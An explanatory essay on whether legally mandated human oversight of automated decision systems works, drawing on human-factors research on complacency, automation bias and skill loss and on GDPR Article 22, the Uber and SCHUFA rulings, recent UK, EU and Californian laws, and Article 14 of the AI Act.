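# Does Legally Required Human Oversight of AI Systems Work?

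## The duty to supervise and the out-of-the-loop problem

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system in use, judges its output, and can step in before or after that output takes effect. Many governments now require it when AI is used for serious decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. The main provisions in the European Union are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a machine takes alone, and Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. Both are based on the assumption that a person working beside a machine will notice when it goes wrong. Psychologists and engineers began testing that assumption in cockpits and control rooms decades before lawmakers wrote it into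 AI law, and much of what they found casts doubt on it.

Suppose a welfare agency uses an algorithm that reads every benefits application, compares the applicant's declared income with their tax records, and recommends paying, refusing or investigating. A benefits officer must supervise the system, and no decision goes out until she approves or changes the recommendation. She reviews eighty cases a day. If the algorithm is wrong once in fifty cases, she sees one or two wrong recommendations a day among nearly eighty right ones, with nothing on her screen to show which are wrong. She would be right 98% of the time if she approved every recommendation without reading it.

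Rubber-stamping means approving outputs as a formality, without a judgement that could have gone the other way. The officer's manager can't easily tell it from careful agreement. Effective oversight has to measurably improve outcomes, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection rules within the EU's own institutions, applies the same standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) considers oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. By that standard, the officer's effectiveness depends on how many wrong recommendations she corrects and how many right ones she wrongly overrides, not on her presence alone.

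### Four different jobs

The benefits officer approves each output, but other people who count as overseers have different roles. A doctor may examine a patient and make her own decision, using a risk score as advice. A fraud analyst may watch a system that blocks payments automatically, stepping in when something looks wrong. An appeals caseworker sees only contested decisions, usually after they have taken effect.

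A human overseer is usually said to be "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and handling exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in-the-loop approval is the strongest and slowest form of control, but it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. On-the-loop monitoring depends on vigilance, which declines over time. Over-the-loop review can handle any volume but detects harm to individuals late.

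Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) give some reason to distrust this vocabulary. They argue in *Humanwashing* that "loop" conveys hardly anything about who does what, and that vendors like the term for that reason. They would rather know whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the person forms a view, and whether it acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction to act. If a manager at the benefits agency changes one setting so that recommendations take effect at five o'clock unless the officer objects, the officer goes from approving decisions to monitoring them, though her screen and job title stay the same.

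The appeals desk has an advantage over the other posts because applicants have already picked out its cases and usually explained what is wrong with them. Errors should be much more common in these cases than in the officer's eighty daily cases, and the reviewer starts with a reason to look for them. But the desk doesn't help people who never appeal.

### What oversight is supposed to achieve

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, writes that legislators want human oversight to combine the accuracy and consistency of government algorithms with the flexibility of a person, and that they also invoke rights and dignity. What it means for oversight to "work" is different for each of these aims.

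- Catching errors. Oversight works if the officer and the algorithm together make fewer mistakes than the algorithm would make alone. Someone can measure this, provided that the right answer comes to light later or that experts can agree on it.
- Preventing discrimination. Oversight works if outcomes become fairer between groups. An officer could correct many individual mistakes and leave a biased pattern in place, because a pattern across ten thousand files does not show in any one of them.
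- Giving individual consideration. Oversight works if someone with the power to depart from the recommendation has actually thought about this applicant's circumstances. It can succeed even when the decision stays the same, so a count of errors will not detect it.
- Keeping someone answerable. Oversight works if an identifiable person can explain the decision and had enough control over it to deserve the praise or blame. A signature satisfies the first half of that at most.

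These aims can conflict. Green draws on the study of "street-level bureaucrats", the judges, police officers and social workers who apply public policy to particular people. They must follow rules so that everyone is treated alike, but also respond to the circumstances of each case. Agencies often buy an algorithm to limit that discretion, and an oversight rule then restores some of it. Suppose the benefits officer overrides a refusal because the applicant has just left hospital and her paperwork is a mess. This is the kind of individual consideration its advocates want, but it may also be inconsistent if another officer would have let the refusal stand.

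Most of the experimental evidence concerns how well people catch errors, because that is what a laboratory can measure. A finding that people are poor monitors weakens the case for human oversight as a safety measure, which is how legislators usually justify it. It does not by itself refute the argument for a human decision-maker on grounds of dignity.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

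The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which concerns chemical plants and power stations. Bainbridge described how system designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them by automating whatever they can. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not automate. They also get two new tasks, checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

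Bainbridge pointed to laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that people cannot watch for unlikely abnormalities themselves, and that an automatic alarm has to do it for them. But then someone must notice when the alarm has failed, and an operator will not watch an alarm closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plant managers had tried to force attention by making operators keep a written log of the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A mandatory "I have reviewed this case" tick-box can have the same problem.

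Bainbridge's sharpest point concerns why the computer was installed. The agency or the plant chose it because it does the job better than the person, taking in more factors and applying more precise criteria, faster. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If her judgement was too poor for the original task, it is unclear why she should prefer it when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". The benefits officer is in this position whenever the algorithm weighs forty variables and she has three minutes and a summary to check its decision.

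One way to let a person check a computer's decisions is to have the computer use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. The other is for the person to redo the whole job. Bainbridge cited an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operators still made the decision themselves and had to check the computer as well. Similarly, an officer who properly examines eighty files a day is doing the work that the agency bought the algorithm to save.

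#### Losing the picture

Taking over is harder still, because it depends on knowledge that operators gain only by doing the task. Bainbridge described operators of manually controlled plants who came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring an automatic plant lacks that feel when an alarm sounds, and must act at once on minimal information.

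Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what will happen next. The out-of-the-loop problem arises when people lose this awareness and the skills that go with it. When people monitor the automation of a task they used to do themselves, they detect failures later and less often, and are worse at taking over.

In the experiment researchers most often cite on the out-of-the-loop problem, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave participants a simulated car-navigation task and varied how much an expert system decided for them. Some participants worked unaided. Others received the system's advice, had to consent to its choice, or could veto it. Under full automation, the system chose and participants watched. Then the system failed and everyone had to decide alone. Those who had worked under full automation took longer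 to decide and scored lower on questions about the situation. Their understanding of what the facts meant had declined more than their perception of the facts. The losses were smaller at intermediate levels of control. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

More recent research on driving supports this. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which motorists using automated driving systems recognised hazards more slowly than those driving actively. They also overestimated their own awareness and readiness to respond. Asking overseers whether they feel in control may therefore be an unreliable way for an agency to check on them.

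Performance depends on more than situation awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two. People can respond badly to a situation they understand, or get by with a poor understanding of it.

#### Complacency

Frequent failures seem to keep people alert to a machine's mistakes only partly, and how reliable the machine is may matter less than whether its reliability stays constant. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions and missed some of them. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either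 low or high. For the rest, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its misses than people with the variable one.

When participants had nothing to do but watch the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the pattern of reliability. This suggests that complacency occurs when busy people shift their attention from a system that seems to be working to other tasks that need it. A benefits officer who must also answer the phone, deal with an inbox and meet a daily target has many such tasks.

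#### Rare errors

Even people who are paying full attention miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a task that resembled baggage screening, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed about 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed about 30%, because people who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

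Improving an algorithm makes its errors rarer, and rarer errors are harder to catch, so the share of errors that get past the overseer can rise even as the total number of errors falls. The public may still be better off because there are fewer errors overall. But an agency cannot assume that overseers will catch the same share of errors after a system improves. Bainbridge considered making the computer fail more often as a remedy, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system.

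#### Skill loss

The last mechanism is the loss of skill over months and years. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge from memory efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced by the time he has to take over, and he is likely to take over in abnormal conditions that call for more skill than usual. The first generation of monitors had once run the plants by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have.

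The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies performed without the tool in the months before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in the mix of patients or in workload could explain some of the drop. Still, the drop is large for such a short exposure, and the doctors were already good at the task.

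It is less clear whether office work follows the same course. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that it does, using the hypothetical example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and loses the ability to recognize a strategic omission. The argument is plausible, but the piece offers no measurements to support it. If it is right, the best person to oversee the benefits algorithm is an officer who spent ten years deciding claims by hand, and the agency no longer gives its officers that experience.

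### More automation, harder falls

All this suggests that the more of a task a machine takes over, the better things go on a normal day and the worse they go when it fails. Researchers named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The psychologists Christopher Wickens and Linda Onnasch, two of its proponents, tested it with colleagues in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, as they recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). A system that recommends an action is more automated than one that only organises the information, and a system that acts unless someone vetoes it is more automated still.

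The team ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how closely the degree of automation correlated with each outcome, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to work by hand. Situation awareness also fell as automation increased, with a correlation of −0.29, but the experiments disagreed. Of the eleven that measured it, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

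The finding most relevant to law is that people tended to perform better in routine operation, but worse after a breakdown, when a system selected the action instead of only helping them assess the situation. In experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. People seem to stay more attentive when they choose an action themselves than when they approve a system's choice. At the benefits agency, an officer should therefore be better prepared for a system failure if the screen sets out the discrepancies between declared and recorded income than if it reads "refuse". The evidence is thin, however, because only six experiments made this comparison, and not all of them measured performance after a breakdown.

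Critics objected that nearly all the participants in the 18 experiments were students or novices. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and varied how much of their operating procedures a computer carried out. Situation awareness increased with automation, and performance in the failure scenarios did not suffer. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the lumberjack model from simple tasks to complex work.

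In their reply, Wickens and colleagues criticized the experiment for, among other things, using a small number of crews and measuring awareness by whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. Their most important complaint was that the simulated failure was in a plant valve, not in the computer system helping the crews, and a working system can be expected to help people deal with a broken valve.

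That objection is decisive for oversight, because an overseer exists to catch the assistant's failures. But it doesn't make the older evidence any stronger, and Wickens and colleagues conceded that whether the effect holds in complex, real work remains an open question. A fair conclusion is that the trade-off is well supported among novices on simple tasks, and that the study that failed to find it among experts tested something else.

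### Telling the failures apart

People often run complacency and automation bias together, and blame "overreliance" for whatever goes wrong. It pays to be fussier, because the remedies differ.

Complacency means failing to look, as when the officer does not open the tax record because the algorithm has been fine all week. Lighter workloads, time set aside only for review, or alarms that direct attention to doubtful cases should help.

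Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead the officer to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission). Errors of omission overlap with complacency, but errors of commission do not have to, since the officer can read the tax record and still talk herself into the machine's answer. In that case, more time will not necessarily help her, but forming her own view before she sees the recommendation might. Separate experiments have studied how often people follow wrong advice from AI systems.

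Skill loss leaves an officer unable to judge a decision. Even if she looks carefully and does not defer to the machine, she will approve a wrong refusal if she no longer remembers how the rules treat irregular income. She needs practice, which alarms and warnings about bias cannot replace. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, giving them time on a simulator. Few budgets reflect her further point that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the human.

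Oversight can also fail because of the overseer's working conditions. The EDPS points out that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. An officer in that position sees the error but lets it through, and it is up to her employer to fix this.

### From the cockpit to the case file

It is unclear how much of this applies to a benefits office, mainly because so many of the experiments come from aviation and process control, where a person watches a continuous process and must take control within seconds or minutes. In much legally required oversight, an officer instead reviews one file at a time, the file does not change while she reads it, and she can put it aside until the next day. Wilson and colleagues go further. A robot or an aircraft has a real control loop, in which sensors send readings to a controller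 and the controller sends instructions back to the machinery, and a human can be part of that loop. A system for deciding claims has no such return path, so in their view there is no loop for a human to be in.

This doubt weakens some of the evidence but hardly affects the rest. The findings about sudden takeover, including the delayed decisions in the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, have little bearing on an officer who faces no emergency. They do apply to someone who monitors a system that acts by itself, and they may also apply to people who supervise AI agents. But people can miss rare targets even without time pressure. Wolfe's volunteers looked at still images, which is closer to casework than to flying. Skills fade from disuse alone. And officers at a desk, like operators in a control room, face the task Bainbridge called impossible, which is to check a machine that was installed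 because it judges better than they do.

Complacency is the hardest problem to assess in the officer's case. One could argue that she is safe from it, since reviewing recommendations is her main job and participants with a single task did well in the simulations. But the malfunctions in those simulations were visible on the display, while a wrong refusal may look exactly like a right one until someone telephones the applicant's former employer. Each such enquiry takes time away from the next file in the queue.

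Casework may even be worse in two respects. First, a pilot who misses an autopilot failure usually finds out soon, but an officer who wrongly approves a refusal may never find out, because the applicant gives up, so she gets no feedback to help her learn how far to trust the system. This point rests more on reasoning than on data. Second, Macnamara (2026) notes that the systems in the early research on automation bias were rudimentary compared with AI. They followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input, whereas an AI system adapts to what it receives, and its designers often build it to resemble an expert. Macnamara therefore expects people to be especially susceptible to AI, and to favour its advice over a person's even when the person's is more accurate.

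## Solely automated decisions under the GDPR and related laws

Under data protection law, an applicant's rights can depend on the benefits officer's part in refusing the claim. If the algorithm refuses a claim by itself, the refusal is a solely automated decision, which EU law allows only under certain conditions. Those conditions do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, which means that someone with the authority, competence and information to change the decision considered doing so. This rule rests on the assumption that people need special protection from a machine's decision only when nobody has properly considered it. The applicant's protection therefore depends heavily on the minimum involvement that counts as meaningful.

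### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, titled *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, begins by giving people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The right covers only decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect them "similarly significantly". Refusing a welfare payment, for example, has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as other examples of decisions the right covers.

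This reads like a right that someone has to claim, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) takes a stronger view. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, Article 22 is a "prohibition in principle" and applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation may take a solely automated decision with serious effects on only three grounds:

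- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent for a solely automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held that these safeguards must include at least the same rights. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Other articles of the GDPR entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

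Human review thus has two roles in Article 22. If a reviewer is meaningfully involved before a decision is made, the article does not apply to that decision. Where the article does apply, review after the decision, at the person's request, is a safeguard. The later reviewer is more likely to find a mistake. She has the same advantages as the appeals desk at the benefits agency, and EU regulators expect her to reassess all the relevant data, including anything new the person provides. The earlier reviewer may be approving eighty files a day. Yet an agency that relies on earlier review to avoid Article 22 no longer has to offer later review under that article.

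### The 1995 Directive and the "token gesture"

An earlier version of the rule appeared in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Member states had to write the Directive into their own laws, and they did so differently. According to the law firm Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, the laws of Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic resembled a general prohibition, while the UK's Data Protection Act 1998 only let people object in writing.

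The GDPR kept the word "solely" without defining it, so the EU's data protection regulators defined it in joint guidance. Under that guidance, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be meaningful rather than a "token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the machine's output to people, without any actual influence on the result, does not count as meaningful oversight.

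It is hard to say whether the benefits officer would pass. She has the authority to change a recommendation and, if she used to decide claims by hand, the competence. But in three minutes she can hardly consider all the relevant data, and if she approves everything, it is doubtful that she influences the result. The regulators want organisations to record how far humans are involved in a decision, and at what stage, but do not ask them to record how many wrong recommendations those humans correct. An officer could therefore satisfy the guidance without providing effective oversight.

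### The loophole argument

Critics have long argued that a rule limited to solely automated decisions invites evasion. In 2019 Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, used the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include humans only as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism", as the blog SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

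1. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.
2. Any human involvement, however slight, stops a decision from being solely automated.
3. Outside Article 22, an organisation needs none of the three special grounds and does not owe the person that article's safeguards.
4. Adding a nominal reviewer costs less than complying with Article 22.
5. Organisations therefore gain by adding nominal reviewers, and people lose their protection although the decisions stay the same.

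The first premise is the text of the law. The third is true, but people lose less than it implies, because the GDPR's general duties of lawfulness, fairness and accuracy still apply, and a welfare applicant may have a separate right of appeal under national law. The fourth will not hold everywhere. A lender that can show automation is necessary for its contracts has less reason to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions, and a platform that makes millions of decisions may find it too expensive to have staff spend even a few seconds on each.

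Regulators reject the second premise, and if they are right the argument fails as stated. But their answer works only if somebody can tell a nominal reviewer from a real one. The organisation writes the review procedure, employs the reviewer and keeps the records, while the applicant sees only a letter of refusal. If courts accept a description of the procedure as proof of real review, an organisation can still use the loophole, provided it has a convincing manual as well as a reviewer. The litigation against Uber is unusually informative because two courts considered the same review process and came to opposite conclusions.

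### Uber and Ola

Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, each driver received a message ending the relationship with no possibility of reactivation. Only one of the messages gave details of the alleged conduct. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

Uber replied that the software only raised a signal. It said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and closed an account only if two employees agreed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention", as the law firm De Clercq reports in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On paper, the process was better than most because it had specialist reviewers, a second opinion, and protocols that required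 staff to look at facts beyond the software's output.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court objected to the lack of evidence that the process had operated as Uber described, not to its design. Uber could not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. The reviewers' qualifications also remained unclear, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*.

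Three of the drivers won. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court thought the interview made actual human intervention plausible enough.

That interview is a sensible thing to look for, because it can give a reviewer information that the software lacks, such as an innocent reason for a strange pattern of trips, and because both sides can later describe what happened. But a reviewer can hear a driver out and then do what the software recommended anyway. The court had to decide whether humans had taken part, not whether they had improved the decisions, so it did not ask how often the risk team cleared drivers whom the software had wrongly flagged. The ruling closes the crudest version of the loophole and makes the others harder to use, but a company could still respond to it by scheduling a five-minute call before every dismissal.

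The drivers also won access to information. Uber had argued that explaining its anti-fraud system would expose trade secrets and help people evade it, but the court found that this did not justify a complete refusal. Uber was slow to comply, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a penalty of €584,000 in October 2023.

The linked case against Ola Cabs, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent, was entirely about information. British drivers asked to see, among other things, the "fraud probability score" Ola had given them, their earning profile and how Ola allocated journeys. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, the court held that Ola had wrongly refused and that its explanation must be full enough for a driver to understand or challenge a decision. This matters for the loophole because a driver who does not know what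 the software recommended will struggle to show that the reviewer merely followed it. But the GDPR guarantees information about a system's logic only for decisions that fall under Article 22, so a driver may have to show that the human review was a sham before obtaining the material that would reveal it.

In a much larger case in 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers on suspicion of fraud and for suspending or permanently removing drivers with low customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints by 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed and denies that its permanent deactivations were automated, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026).

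The fine leaves open how much human involvement is enough. The authority found what CNIL, the French regulator, calls a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026), so it did not have to decide whether a token reviewer would count. But a fine of that size makes the fourth step of the loophole argument more plausible. If having nobody in the process can cost €825 million, hiring a few hundred people to click "approve" looks cheap by comparison, and a company that does so will have a strong incentive to claim that they do more than that.

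### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

Uber ran both the software and the review, whereas in the SCHUFA case two organisations shared the process, and each could say the other was responsible for the part that mattered.

SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked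 the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself a solely automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court applied three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term the Court read broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's calculation did. Third, it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. On this condition, the Court relied on the German judges' finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played such a determining role, it counted as a decision about the applicant even though a bank would issue the refusal.

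The Court also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in OQ's protection and make Article 22 easy to circumvent. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could not get it from the bank either, because lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores.

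Under SCHUFA, a loan officer's review at the bank may come too late, because the automated decision can take place before the file reaches her. Suppose she opens every file, reads the score and refuses the loan whenever it is low. The Amsterdam judges would have to ask whether her review was real. Under SCHUFA, a court can instead ask how much the bank's results depend on the score, which is easier to establish than what an employee was thinking.

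Under the judgment, SCHUFA could still lawfully produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applied. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether national law authorised the practice. That court had serious doubts, because the relevant German provision regulates the use of scores and does not mention their production.

The Court also set no threshold for "strong" reliance. Refusal in almost all cases qualifies, but it is unclear whether a bank would qualify if it followed the score in 80% of cases and could show that its staff made further enquiries in the rest.

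Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) points out that whether a credit score is a decision now depends on what its buyer does with it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that relies on it alone and information at a bank that weighs it with other evidence. Yet the agency must inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know which bank, landlord, employer or insurer will buy the score. Genicot suggests that one solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how anyone will use them.

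The hardest case is an organisation that runs its own algorithm, as the benefits agency does. The CJEU's argument from reliance seems to apply if the officer nearly always follows the recommendation, because the recommendation then determines the outcome. But its argument about missing information does not apply, because the agency runs the algorithm and makes the final decision, so it could explain either. The Court also tied its concern about circumvention to situations with three parties. A later court could apply SCHUFA to in-house systems or confine it to bought-in scores, and that choice would affect a great many public agencies and employers.

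### Diverging rules in Britain and Europe

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Article 22A puts into law the regulators' idea that a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached "by means of profiling", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

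The bigger change is that the law no longer prohibits most significant decisions made by machine alone. British organisations may now make them on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, though strict limits remain for sensitive data. In return, they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A company has less incentive to hire a nominal reviewer, since it no longer needs one to avoid a ban, but some incentive remains because a reviewer who counts as meaningful still exempts the company from those safeguards. People in Britain have lost a default protection and must now rely on rights they have to exercise themselves.

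In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on the regulation of AI. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make involvement meaningful. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. If automation bias is as common as psychologists believe, even conscientious reviewers will often fail to meet this standard when they see the recommendation first. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act in the time available. The committee's recommendations, which include a new AI bill and an independent statutory oversight body, are not law.

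The European Commission has also proposed loosening Article 22. Its "digital omnibus" package of November 2025 would restate the prohibition as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also considerably widen the existing contract exception by letting a company rely on it even if a human could have taken the decision. As in Britain, a nominal reviewer would be less useful to companies because they would have fewer restrictions to evade. Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must approve the proposal for it to become law.

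### Laws that require the reviewer

Another approach is to require human involvement instead of exempting decisions that involve a human from the rules. Article 14 of the AI Act does this for high-risk systems, and two recent employment laws do it for workers.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps such as Uber's. Its best-known measure, discussed in Linklaters' *The EU Platform Work Directive*, is a presumption that platform workers are employees. Member states had to put the directive's rules on algorithms into national law by 2 December 2026. These rules apply to decisions that automated systems take or support, so a platform cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff need the competence, training and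 authority to override them. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems on workers at least every two years. A worker who asks for a review of a decision is entitled to a reasoned reply within two weeks.

The Directive also protects overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which addresses the fear of overriding that the EDPS identified. A reviewer without that fear may still agree with the software out of habit.

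California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) uses a different test. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with information such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

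This is more specific than a duty to be "meaningfully involved", because a reviewer who has to produce evidence beyond the machine's score must at least consult another source. But SmarterArticles raises the fair concern that reviewers will check the machine's conclusion against its own numbers. If a warehouse system flags a packer as slow, his personnel record may consist largely of earlier ratings from the same system. A reviewer who cites those ratings has not corroborated the flag, though it might take an investigation to discover this.

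Enforcement may be the weaker part. The worker learns only afterward that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, because the legislature dropped the advance notice requirement that Newsom objected to when he vetoed an earlier bill in 2025. Penalties run to $500 per violation, and only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring a case. Unlike the Uber drivers, a packer who suspects that nobody really reviewed his file cannot sue to find out.

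## Effective oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Data protection law and the new employment laws regulate the organisation that makes a decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act starts with the company that builds the system. Much of the Act follows the pattern of product safety law, and it divides responsibility for oversight between two parties. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it.

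Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as the AI in a surgical robot. Others serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including education, hiring, credit scoring and migration control. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

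### What the two articles require

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has four general paragraphs and a fifth that requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications.

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively".

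Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that this paragraph does not mention human autonomy, though legal scholars often treat autonomy as the reason for human oversight. Because Article 14 justifies oversight by the harm it prevents, and not by autonomy or dignity, evidence that people miss errors is directly relevant to whether oversight achieves its purpose.

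Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must build these measures into it where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
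- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

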